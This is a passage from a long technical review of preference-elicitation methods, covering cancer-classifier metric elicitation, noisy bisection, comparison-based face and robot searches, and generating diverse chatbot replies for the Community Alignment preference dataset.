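| S10 | 0.141 | 0.859 | 6.1 | 87% |

Everyone gave more weight to missed cancers. Six of the ten people got practically the same result, since their weights, 0.125 and 0.141, are neighboring values on the search's grid. The ratios are less precise when the weight on true negatives is small. Even if every answer was right, someone with a measured weight of 0.031 could have a true weight anywhere from 0.016 to 0.047, which puts the ratio anywhere from 20 to 63. For a weight of 0.125, the same tolerance gives a ratio between 6.1 and 8.1. Getting every ratio to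 within, say, 20% would require searching longer at the low end.

The ten participants were current or former graduate students aged 25 to 28, not doctors. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some, and three did not answer that question. This hardly matters for testing the procedure, but nobody should use these preferences to set a hospital's threshold.

### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

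In total the metrics predicted 136 of 150 choices, or 91%, and nine of the ten match rates were above 85%. Both Hiranandani and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for these figures. An obvious baseline is always choosing the classifier that misses fewer cancers, especially since most of the annotators said in interviews afterwards that they had preferred that option.

We can calculate how often this rule agrees with each metric by plotting every candidate as a point, with true positives on one axis and true negatives on the other. Hiranandani drew the fifteen pairs from a disc. If the draw favored no direction, the line from one candidate to the other is equally likely to point in any direction, and the rule and the metric disagree with probability arctan(a₀/a₁)/π.

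| Weight on true negatives | People | Rule and metric agree | Expected disagreements in 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 99% | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 3 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 0.141 | 3 | 95% | 0.8 |
| 0.328 | 1 | 86% | 2.2 |
| 0.359 | 1 | 84% | 2.4 |

For eight of the ten people, the rule and the metric would differ on fewer than one pair in fifteen on average. Over all 150 pairs, we would expect them to differ on about nine. The rule would have predicted between about 127 and 141 choices, depending on which of those nine the metric got right, compared with 136 for the metrics. So the check can't show that five rounds of searching predicted people's choices better than a rule anyone could have written in advance.

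The match rates are also high partly because many of the pairs were easy. In about half of them, one candidate had both fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms, so any metric with positive weights ranks it first. Even plain accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, would agree with a weight of 0.125 on 80% of random pairs. If all 14 mismatches came from the roughly 75 pairs with a trade-off, the match rate on those pairs was 81%. For S5, four mismatches in seven or eight such pairs would be about what guessing produces. Fifteen questions are also too few to estimate one person's match rate precisely. A result of 13 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%.

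Another difficulty is that the pairs in the check came from a disc centered on the confusion matrix of a classifier that flips a coin for every patient. These candidates missed between 7.5 and 27.5 of the 35 cancers per 100 patients and raised between 22.5 and 42.5 false alarms, whereas most candidates in the search made few errors. If people's preferences are exactly linear, the trade-off is the same in both regions. But S2 reported trying to minimize missed cancers, though "not when very large number of false positives were there", which suggests that false alarms may count for more once there are many of them. In that case, a mismatch could mean that the person applies a different trade-off to bad classifiers and that the search was right about the good ones.

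A more useful check would include pairs on which the metric and the simple rule disagree. For example, one classifier could miss 15 cancers and raise 38 false alarms, and another could miss 16 and raise 28. The rule ranks the first higher, but a metric with a ratio of 7 ranks the second higher, because ten fewer false alarms outweigh one more missed cancer. Fifteen such questions would separate the two explanations much better than fifteen random ones.

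The search answers are better evidence that people made trade-offs. In the search, the lower of two thresholds always misses fewer cancers, so anyone who strictly followed the rule would choose it every time and end with a weight of 0.016, which nobody did. This is evidence of trade-offs only if people could see the difference in missed cancers, and the display may have hidden it.

### What people could read from the charts

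Each candidate classifier appeared as a flow chart and a bar chart of its results for 100 patients. Hiranandani adapted both from designs that Shen and colleagues tested on 483 people in a task about predicting reoffending, and added the totals for each diagnosis and prediction. The annotators shared their screens over a video call so the researchers could watch them work. After a few rounds, people tended to look only at the flow charts, and some later read only the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms. Hiranandani concludes that the flow chart alone may be better, perhaps with only those two numbers. This seems sensible, since the other counts add no information to the choice.

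Showing errors per 100 patients is too coarse for the last rounds. Suppose the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes 3 errors per 100 patients. On the kind of curve Hiranandani fitted, raising the threshold from 0.109 to 0.125 adds only 0.04 missed cancers per 100 patients and removes 0.3 false alarms. Rounded to whole numbers, both charts would show no missed cancers and about five false alarms. Per 10,000 patients, the annotator would see 25 missed cancers and 479 false alarms at the lower threshold, and 29 and 450 at the higher one, so she could compare them. Hiranandani recommends larger denominators for this reason, and reports that some pairs showed equal missed cancers but different false alarms. In such a pair, any sensible annotator picks the option with fewer false alarms, however she weighs the two errors, and the search moves towards a higher weight on true negatives. An annotator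 who strictly followed the simple rule could therefore have ended above 0.016 through rounding alone.

Close choices can still be hard when the numbers are larger. At a ratio of 7, the two options in this example are worth 654 and 653 false alarms. S4 found it hard to choose when the numbers were close. The researchers noticed that people took longer over close pairs, but did not time their answers. Hiranandani recommends measuring response time in future, since slow answers may indicate weak preferences.

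In the interviews, all ten people said that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two confusion matrices was easier. Ali and colleagues take this as further evidence that the method is effective. It is better evidence that such a method is needed, because people can find a question easier without answering it more accurately. Both publications recommend asking for an intuitive guess at the ratio as a baseline. It would be better to ask for it before the comparisons start, since seeing fifteen trade-offs could influence the guess.

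The other guidelines concern wording and context:

- Write "predicted as high risk" in place of "labeled as high risk", because some people familiar with machine learning took the label to mean the true diagnosis.
- Offer percentages within each true group, such as the share of cancers missed, alongside the counts.
- Put the true diagnoses, which are the same for every candidate, on the left of the flow chart and the predictions on the right.
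- Describe the consequences of each error, including money, distress and the side effects of treatment.

The last of these could change people's answers as well as make them easier to give. Some people said they would have chosen differently if they had known the stage of the cancer. If so, the study measured preferences about an unspecified cancer, which each person may have imagined differently.

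### After a wrong answer

Hiranandani's search never repeated a question or revisited an answer. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that an annotator can answer wrongly only when the two candidates' scores differ by less than a fixed amount. In a random utility model, by contrast, an annotator can make a mistake however large the difference is.

If Hiranandani's assumption holds, wrong answers do limited harm. They can occur only when the scores are close, which on this curve means near the best threshold. If one such answer pushes the range past that threshold, the later questions lie outside the zone of confusion, or soon leave it, and correct answers to them move the range back towards the threshold. The final error grows with the square root of the largest score gap that can cause a mistake. People slowed down on close pairs, which fits the claim that close pairs cause errors but does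 not show whether people always get the easy ones right. Neither publication reports whether any of the 14 mismatches occurred on pairs where one candidate was better on both counts.

A mistake on an easy pair does much more damage, as it did with the brevity dial. Suppose the person whose best threshold is 0.125 misreads the charts in the first round and chooses 0.5 over 0.25. She then correctly prefers 0.5 to 0.75, so the computer keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75. After that she always chooses the lowest threshold on offer, but the search still ends at 0.266. The investigator would conclude that she considers a missed cancer as bad as 2.8 false alarms, when her real figure is 7.

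*Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, a 2021 workshop paper by Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, addresses this by replacing plain bisection with a method close to probabilistic bisection. If the investigator assumes each verdict has an 80% chance of being correct, five correct verdicts after the wrong first one bring the query down to 0.12, close to the true 0.125. Robertson's 2022 master's thesis of the same title covers both noise that is the same everywhere and noise that depends on the query's location.

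This protection would require many more answers than Hiranandani's annotators gave. In the later *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) repeat each question until it is settled by the same kind of power-one test that Cao and Bayati use. With a 5% risk of error, settling one question takes at least ten answers, while Hiranandani's entire search takes at most 15. A small study could use fewer answers by repeating only the first round or two, where a mistake moves the estimate furthest.

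Robertson and colleagues also question whether people should compare confusion matrices at all. They cite research suggesting that people judge concrete cases more easily than abstract summaries, so they have the expert diagnose individual patients instead. If she diagnoses cancer in a patient whose estimated probability of cancer is 0.2, her threshold is probably lower than that. The method then picks a patient whose probability is near the current estimate of her threshold. In simulations on breast cancer data, with simulated experts who saw only 15 of the 30 recorded features, the average error in the estimated threshold was 0.06 after 15 diagnoses, compared with 0.18 for an existing method that did not choose its cases adaptively. The approach should appeal to doctors, who diagnose patients every day and rarely choose between confusion matrices. But it requires expertise that most of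 Hiranandani's annotators lacked, and Robertson and colleagues did not test it with people.

### Has a larger study followed?

The paper by Ali and colleagues reports the same study as the thesis, although it appeared a year later and describes its work as the first implementation of metric elicitation. Its ten people have the same ages and education, and its table of weights and match rates is identical. The paper leaves out some of the thesis's advice, including the guidelines on smoothing and larger denominators. It also describes the candidates as coming directly from the test data, without mentioning a smoothed curve. This difference matters for repeating the experiment because unsmoothed data could produce many more identical pairs.

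Hiranandani planned a more comprehensive study with more people, but no larger live study seems to have appeared. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues later extended the method in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2022) to metrics that can penalize an additional false alarm more when there are already many, as S2's remark suggests they should. They tested this extension on simulated annotators. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) continues this work and still cites the high cost of people's feedback as a reason to ask few questions. Hiranandani's study was fairly cheap to run because each person made at most 30 comparisons, including the check. Repeating it with doctors, a finer display and pairs that test the simple rule would not cost much more per person.

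## Searching in several dimensions with film actors and robots

The brevity dial and the cancer threshold each involved one number, but most preferences involve several. Suppose the chatbot has a second dial, for formality. A user's ideal is then a point on a square, with brevity on one axis and formality on the other. In an ideal-point model, candidates are points in the same space as the user's ideal, and she likes a candidate less the further it is from that ideal. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) develops methods for finding the ideal point and tests them on simulated answers.

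### Cutting a square instead of a line

For any two candidates on the square, the line that crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle separates the points nearer to one candidate from those nearer to the other. The user's choice therefore shows which side of the line her ideal is on. The same rule holds with three features, where the boundary is a plane, and with more, where it is a hyperplane.

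Suppose her ideal is 0.3 for brevity and 0.8 for formality. The investigator shows her replies at (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5). The boundary between them is a vertical line at brevity 0.5. She picks the first reply, which rules out the right half of the square. The next pair, (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), has a horizontal boundary at formality 0.5. She picks the second reply, and only the top left quarter remains.

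Halving both ranges took two answers, so matching the precision of the five-question search on both dials takes ten. Canal and colleagues proved more generally that, however the investigator chooses the questions, each halving of the typical error eventually takes at least about as many answers as there are features.

A boundary can also be diagonal. Comparing (0.25, 0.25) with (0.75, 0.75) tests both dials at once, and the boundary runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. The user's ideal is only 0.07 from that line, so she would find the choice hard. When answers are noisy, the investigator can shift probability toward the side she chooses, as in probabilistic bisection.

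### Uncertain for the investigator, easy for the person

After the first answer, a vertical boundary at brevity 0.25 would have split the remaining rectangle as evenly as the horizontal one. The horizontal boundary is better because the possible ideals lie farther from it, 0.25 on average compared with 0.125, and people usually answer more reliably when their ideal is far from the boundary. Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, proved a version of this for a bell-shaped cloud of probable ideals: the most informative boundary through the center is perpendicular to the cloud's widest direction.

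The spacing of the candidates matters too, as it did in Cao and Bayati's search. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 meters per second. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits that range in half, and so does comparing 2.5 with 7.5, but hardly anyone could tell the first two speeds apart, while most people could choose between the second two.

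Their criterion, information gain, captures the difference:

information gain = H(investigator's prediction) − average H(person's choice)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain in the person's choice if the investigator knew her preference. For both pairs of speeds, the first term is 1 bit. If people pick the speed nearer their ideal 52% of the time for the close pair and 90% for the distant pair, the gains are about 0.001 and 0.53 bits, so an answer about the distant pair gives about 460 times as much information as an answer about the close pair.

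Volume removal, an older and popular criterion, doesn't account for this. For two candidates, it means maximizing p(1 − p), the measure from the Stanford slides, with p taken from the investigator's prediction. Two identical candidates have p = 0.5 and so get the highest possible score, although comparing them provides no information. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the method works in practice only because computers usually fail to find this useless optimum.

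### Looking for a film actor

*Fast Interactive Search with a Scale-Free Comparison Oracle* (Chumbalov, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tested a search of this kind on people. Each participant looked for a given actor among 513 photographs. The computer, which did not know the target, showed four faces at a time, and the participant clicked on the one most like the target. The computer recorded each click as three pairwise comparisons (Chumbalov, 2023, *Stochastic Models for Comparison-based Search*). It used comparisons from earlier users, not measurements of the faces' features, to place the actors in a five-dimensional space, so that faces people judged similar lay close together.

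The noise model, called γ-CKL, gives the probability that a person picks face i over face j as

P(i chosen over j) = d_j^γ / (d_i^γ + d_j^γ)

where d_i and d_j are the distances from the target to each face, and a larger γ (gamma) means more reliable answers. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of −γ ln d for each face. It makes only the ratio of the distances matter. GaussSearch, the method from the 2019 paper, assumes instead that accuracy depends on the target's distance from the boundary relative to a fixed amount of noise. The table compares the two models at the settings used in the study, for a target that lies on a straight line between two candidates.

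| Distances to the two candidates | Accuracy, GaussSearch | Accuracy, γ-CKL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 69% | 89% |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 52% | 89% |

If GaussSearch's model is right, questions become less informative as the search nears its target. Under γ-CKL's model, the investigator can keep moving the candidates closer together, and each halving of the distance between them takes the same number of questions.

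That can't hold at every scale. With the same settings, γ-CKL predicts that someone whose ideal speed is 4.95 meters per second would pick 4.9 over 5.1 about 96% of the time, yet Bıyık and colleagues call those two speeds indistinguishable. A search among only 513 faces may never reach such fine differences. In a held-out check on about 50,000 recorded comparisons of actors, γ-CKL predicted 86.3% of choices, GaussSearch's model 85.0%, and an older model with γ fixed at 2 79.1%.

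### Backing out of a mistake

The 2023 paper's main theoretical result is a search that can undo its errors. The computer starts each stage with a region, say a square, and discards all earlier answers. It asks questions until it can zoom in to a square half as wide or back out to one four times as wide. The smaller squares overlap and can extend a little past the edge of the current one, so a target near an edge still falls well inside one of them. If a mistake has left the target outside the current square, the new answers tend to favor the area past the edge, and the computer backs out. In the practical version, it zooms in when a smaller square holds more than a set share of the probability, say 95%, and backs out when the current square holds less than 5%.

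A mistaken retreat sets the search back two halvings, so right moves must clearly outnumber wrong ones. If more than 90% of moves are right, the search has at most about a 1.2% chance of being more than two retreats away from a square containing the target. Under γ-CKL, accuracy doesn't fall as the squares shrink, so each stage needs only a limited number of answers and the expected distance to the target falls exponentially. The computer stops after a fixed number of questions. Chumbalov and colleagues tested this search only on simulated users who followed the γ-CKL formula.

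The live study used a simpler search without backtracking. The computer kept a probability for each actor and found the two directions in which the probable targets varied most. Along each direction, it showed two unseen faces, one on either side of the center. After each click, it raised the probability of the actors who would make that click likely if they were the target. As in probabilistic bisection, later clicks could make up for a misleading one. But the computer never showed a face twice, so a participant who overlooked the target could not find it later. The search ended when the participant found the target among the four faces.

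### How much faster was the new search?

Chumbalov and colleagues recruited 24 people on a university campus and gave each ten targets. Participants used each method for about half of their searches, without knowing which was which, and almost every target came up once with each method.

| | γ-CKL search | GaussSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 103 | 104 |
| Average questions per search | 18.83 ± 1.257 | 22.08 ± 1.658 |
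| Average time per question | 11.62 seconds | 13.19 seconds |

Both methods needed far fewer questions than showing random faces, which would take about 64 on average. Five perfect four-way choices could single out one of 513 faces, so noise and an imperfect map of the faces presumably account for many of the questions beyond five. The new search needed 15% fewer questions than GaussSearch and took about 25% less time, if we multiply the average number of questions by the average time per question.

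The paper reports that the improvement is statistically significant, but if the ± figures are standard errors, the difference of 3.25 questions has a standard error of about 2.1. That is too large for significance unless matching the searches by target removed much of the variation. The two methods also stored their beliefs differently and used separately learned maps, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from the noise model.

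Success rate is not a meaningful measure for either method, because no face repeats and anyone who keeps clicking and recognizes the target will find it within 129 screens. Participants are more likely to fail by giving up, and five of the 24 did fewer than ten searches. Chumbalov reports no particularly strong outliers among the searches they completed, but doesn't say how many searches were abandoned midway.

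The targets were also easier to find than average, because the researchers chose only actors with at least 100 comparisons. In an earlier test with five people, Chumbalov and colleagues had found that actors with more comparisons took fewer questions to find. With a map built from only 1,000 comparisons, the search did no better than showing random faces, but it improved greatly as the number of comparisons rose towards 40,000.

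### Robots and the price of a question

In Bıyık and colleagues' study, people chose between two robot movements. The researchers assumed that each person scores a movement by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Each answer therefore divides the space of possible weights in two, as in Hiranandani's study of cancer classifiers.

Bıyık and colleagues also proposed a stopping rule that gives each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information. The robot finds the question with the largest information gain minus penalty, and stops if that difference is negative. They proved that planning further ahead would not change this decision, because a later question can't be expected to add more than the best one available now.

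Suppose a question is worth asking only if it yields at least 0.1 bits of information. If the investigator predicts that both answers are equally likely, the person's answer must then match their preference at least 68% of the time. Choosing the threshold is harder, because nobody knows how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set a lower threshold for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others. They tuned the threshold on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 more, for whom the rule stopped the questions at close to the best moment.

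They did not try the rule on people. Each person answered a fixed 30 questions, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order. Fifteen people used simulators, one for driving and one for a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with an arm. In all three settings, people rated the information-gain questions easier. Volume removal gave them several pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the two simulator tasks, each person compared two movements, each optimized for the weights from one of the methods. On average they preferred the one from information gain. This check is useful because it tests the behavior people would get, though volume removal is a weak baseline.

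Easy questions can still confuse people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that informative questions may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering, and proposes questions that also reveal what the robot has learned so far. In its simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, robots that asked these questions learned as quickly as robots that chose questions only for how informative they were.

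### A 2026 framework, tested mostly without people

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) return to the ideal-point model. They argue that people struggle to compare near-identical candidates and also very different ones, which offer little common ground. Their noise model assumes that a person's error in judging a candidate grows with its distance from her ideal. As in γ-CKL, the probability of each choice depends only on the ratio of the two candidates' distances from that ideal.

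Their method, Info-Synth, places the two candidates on opposite sides of the current estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. By their rough calculation, each should be about as far from the estimate as the true ideal is likely to be, so the candidates move closer together as the search progresses. They tested the framework in three ways:

| Task | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
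| Finding a point in an artificial space | Simulated users | Smaller errors than GaussSearch when answers were noisier |
| Tuning a simulated wheeled robot | A program that compared how closely the robot followed a path | Lowest error in every test |
| Predicting choices between summaries of Reddit posts | Three annotators, through choices they had made earlier | About as accurate as scoring every available pair, with less computing |

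The first comparison favors Info-Synth because the simulated users followed its noise model, and Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that GaussSearch was not designed for that model. The robot task involved tuning three gains, which set how strongly a controller corrects the robot's errors. The paper motivates this task with engineers' subjective judgements, such as whether a movement looks too jittery, but the program that stood in for the engineer measured only distance from the path. Only the summary test used human choices, with 1,874 from the main annotator and 1,010 and 837 from the other two. Nobody answered live, so the computer could ask only questions that these annotators had already answered.

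### From faces to chatbot replies

The rule for choosing questions should carry over to chatbot replies. The investigator would ask about pairs where the annotator can easily choose but the investigator can't predict which reply she will prefer. This requires a known feature space in which every reply has coordinates and distance from an annotator's ideal point predicts her choices.

Coordinates supplied by a language model may not suit the purpose. For the Reddit test, Nadagouda and colleagues fed each post together with a summary into a small language model and reduced the output to 128 numbers. With that many dimensions, each halving of the typical error would take at least about 128 questions under Canal and colleagues' limit, even if every answer were perfect. The coordinates also describe the post and the summary together, so the preference model gives an annotator a single ideal point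 for all posts, even though a good summary of one post is a bad summary of another.

Similarity to a target also differs from preference. The participants looking for an actor had a definite target and could recognize it when it appeared, whereas a chatbot user who finds a reply she likes can't know whether she would like another one better. Some features also have no ideal point in the middle of their range. Users want answers to be as accurate as possible, for instance, so accuracy fits the weighted sums from the robot studies better.

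Even for similarity, distance is an imperfect model. Chumbalov notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky found similarity judgements that break basic rules of distance, and gives an example in which 60% of respondents thought one actor looked more like the target than another. A poor map slows the face search, but the participant still recognizes the right face at the end. When the search is for a preference, a poor map can lead to the wrong ideal, and the investigator may never find out without a held-out check.

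## Generating candidate responses for the Community Alignment dataset

The searches for faces and cancer classifiers drew on candidates that already existed or that a formula could supply. A developer who wants comparisons of chatbot replies has to generate the replies first, usually by having a model answer the same prompt several times. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, a religious annotator still picks one, perhaps for its tone, but her choice doesn't show whether she would have preferred a religious reply. Collecting more comparisons of these candidates doesn't help, because none of them includes a religious reply.

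### Do replies vary less than preferences?

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed people to find out how common this problem is. The survey used replies that differed along two dimensions Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

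The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. For each prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote short answers from different perspectives, and the researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth candidate was the model's default answer. About 70% of the sets concerned the two dimensions above. The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose a favorite from each set of four answers.

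A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Zhang and colleagues left out the times people chose the default and averaged the rest for each person. In all five countries, the scores centered near 0.5 and spread widely to both sides. 21 language models answered the same prompts, and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models scored high on both dimensions. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The models leaned less towards secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may lean differently.

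The evidence that models lean one way is good, but the evidence that people differ from one another is weaker because each person's score is based on so few choices. A participant saw about 14 sets of responses, roughly seven per dimension. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves about three choices per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three other responses, scores based on three choices would also center on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so chance affects them much less. The survey does establish that people often choose traditional and survival responses when offered them, and that models seldom write them.

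### Getting one model to disagree with itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. Developers usually run the prompt several times independently at a temperature near 1.

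Randomly varying the wording of replies doesn't randomly vary the values they express. In sets of four replies drawn this way, the models gave at least one reply expressing traditional values for 15% of prompts on average, and at least one expressing survival values for 30%. We would expect the 15% figure if 4% of single replies were traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, it would take 23 draws to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional reply. Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values.

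They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. A simple version works as follows:

1. The developer asks one model, in a single request, for four responses that "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes the first response.
3. That response is now part of the text on which the model's next probabilities depend. Given the instruction to be diverse, a second response of the same kind becomes less likely. The third and fourth follow in the same way.
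4. A program splits the text into four candidates and shows them to the annotator.

With this method, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o's replies to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" under both methods. The table paraphrases them.

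| | Four separate draws | One joint request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees and asks what is on the user's mind | Agrees, and suggests that the user may need a break or some company |
| 2 | Agrees and asks what the user is putting off | Suggests talking through the task instead |
| 3 | Agrees, adds that everyone procrastinates, and asks what is on the user's mind | Recommends five minutes of work, since chatting may be another delay |
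| 4 | Agrees, and adds that talking about the task can help | Agrees, and says that life isn't all about productivity |

All four replies in the first column open with "Of course!", so a choice among them mostly reflects small differences in wording. A choice in the second column shows whether the user wants permission to rest or a push to start. The method works better with some models than others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote four replies that all welcomed a chat, even when asked for diverse values.

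Another way to get contrasting responses is to select them from text people have already written. *CommunityBench* (2026) does this with Reddit comments. A program repeatedly picks comments that are close in meaning to the request but different from those it has already picked. It then fills each set with comments that vary in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any pair that is too similar. Real comments avoid the artificial variety of responses a model writes when asked to vary them, but most don't read like a chatbot's replies.

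### Learning a preference from the candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They took prompts from PRISM and assembled three sets of candidates: replies sampled separately from Llama, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies requested jointly from Llama. A GPT-4o judge played an annotator who cares about only one value and picked the reply that expressed it most. They used these choices to adapt Llama, and the same judge compared the adapted model's replies with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no detectable change. The table gives the results for the 70B model after direct preference optimization.

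| Value to learn | Llama, separate draws | 21 models, separate draws | Llama, joint request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The result in the first row is consistent with Llama's default replies already leaning secular, because a choice between two equally secular replies contains no information about secular values. Using 21 models hardly helped, since they all leaned the same way.

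Joint requests gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of four values, four methods of adaptation and two sizes of Llama. In the exception, the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples of choices that favored survival values, and its win rate was 43% with joint requests and 49% with PRISM's original replies.

This is strong evidence that uniform candidates prevent learning, but weaker evidence that joint requests would help when people make the choices, since people weigh accuracy, tone and length as well as values, and sometimes choose inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is the weaker one because it covers only two dimensions of value.

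### Collecting the choices

For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues collected choices from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Annotators began with prompts the researchers supplied and then wrote their own, and each conversation ran for two to four turns. At every turn, they picked one of four responses based on personal opinion, without a rubric. In the first turn, three of the responses came from one request that asked for them together, and the fourth was Llama's default. In later turns, all four came from one such request.

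| | Anthropic's dialogue dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per annotator | unknown | 6 | 26 |

A 2025 version of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reported almost 200,000 comparisons. The larger total includes a second wave of collection in September and October 2025, which targeted groups underrepresented in the first.

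Each comparison in the Community Alignment dataset must be one choice among four responses rather than a strict pairwise comparison, because the median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, or about 2.6 per conversation. Each choice implies that the annotator preferred one response to three others, which gives about 700,000 pairs in all. But the three pairs from one choice are not independent, and the choice doesn't show how the annotator would rank the three rejected responses.

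Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One liked a response for its "measured advice" about a child's development. These explanations are particularly useful here because responses with different values also differ in other ways, and the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement over the same responses. Llama generated these shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, health, human rights and some other subjects. They therefore leave out topics on which people's values probably conflict most. Annotators could raise such topics in their own prompts, but then presumably only one person judged the responses.

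The researchers gave every annotator ten training tasks to catch careless answers. Some were attention tests in which only one response fitted the prompt. If the prompt asked for a science essay, the other three responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. Attention tests identify people who don't read the responses, but a careful annotator who hesitates between two good responses will pass.

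The sample is broader than most but not representative. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people to balance age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but they could not balance education as well. About 77% of the American annotators had completed post-secondary education. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions and the written reasons were in English. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software.

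### How many responses to show

More candidates could make each choice more informative, but someone has to generate and read them. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze a common procedure in which a model draws N responses independently, someone picks the best, and that response is paired with either the worst or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison. They assume that all responses have one true ranking and that the choice of the best is always right.

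Raising N has two opposite effects, which are easiest to calculate in a simplified version where the rejected response comes from a separate draw. Suppose response A is better than 90% of what the model produces and B is better than 60%. Because of the separate draw, the data sometimes place B above A, but this becomes rarer as N grows. If each individual response is rare, the learned gap between their scores is about

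(N − 1) × ln(0.9 / 0.6)

The table gives this gap as a probability, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column shows how often both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the model's output.

| N | Learned chance that A beats B | Pairs from the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 99.8% | under 0.001% |

A wide gap is useful when labels are scarce, because a reward model can put A above B even if its score estimates are rough. But with N = 16 the chosen response is almost always excellent, so the reward model sees almost no comparisons between two mediocre responses and may rank them badly. These missing comparisons matter more when labels are plentiful, because random error is then small. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when labels are the bottleneck, and a smaller N with more pairs when generation is.

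Their experiments mostly support this. On artificial data, N = 8 did better with few labels, but with 131,072 labels N = 2 was ahead by up to ten percentage points. They also used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with an existing reward model labeling the pairs instead of people. On these prompts, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, which is a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). The smaller N never overtook the larger one here.

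Whether the first option saves people's time depends on how much work it takes to find the best response. A simple tournament needs N − 1 pairwise comparisons, but Pukdee and colleagues write that it needs at most ⌈log₂ N⌉, which is the number of rounds. With 16 candidates, the four rounds contain 8, 4, 2 and 1 comparisons, or 15 in total. No method can do better in general, because every candidate except the best must lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

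By the paper's count, N = 2 and N = 16 would each take 8,192 comparisons in the UltraFeedback experiment. The correct count for N = 16 is 30,720, almost four times as many as for N = 2. Noise makes the tournament even less attractive, because if the best response wins each comparison 80% of the time, it has only a 41% chance of winning all four rounds.

An annotator could avoid the tournament by viewing all 16 candidates at once. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this may be easy with images, and their advice to use a large N makes sense there. With chatbot replies, the annotator would still have to read twice as much text in total as with N = 2. Four short responses, as in Community Alignment, seem a reasonable compromise, although neither paper compares this number with others using human annotators.

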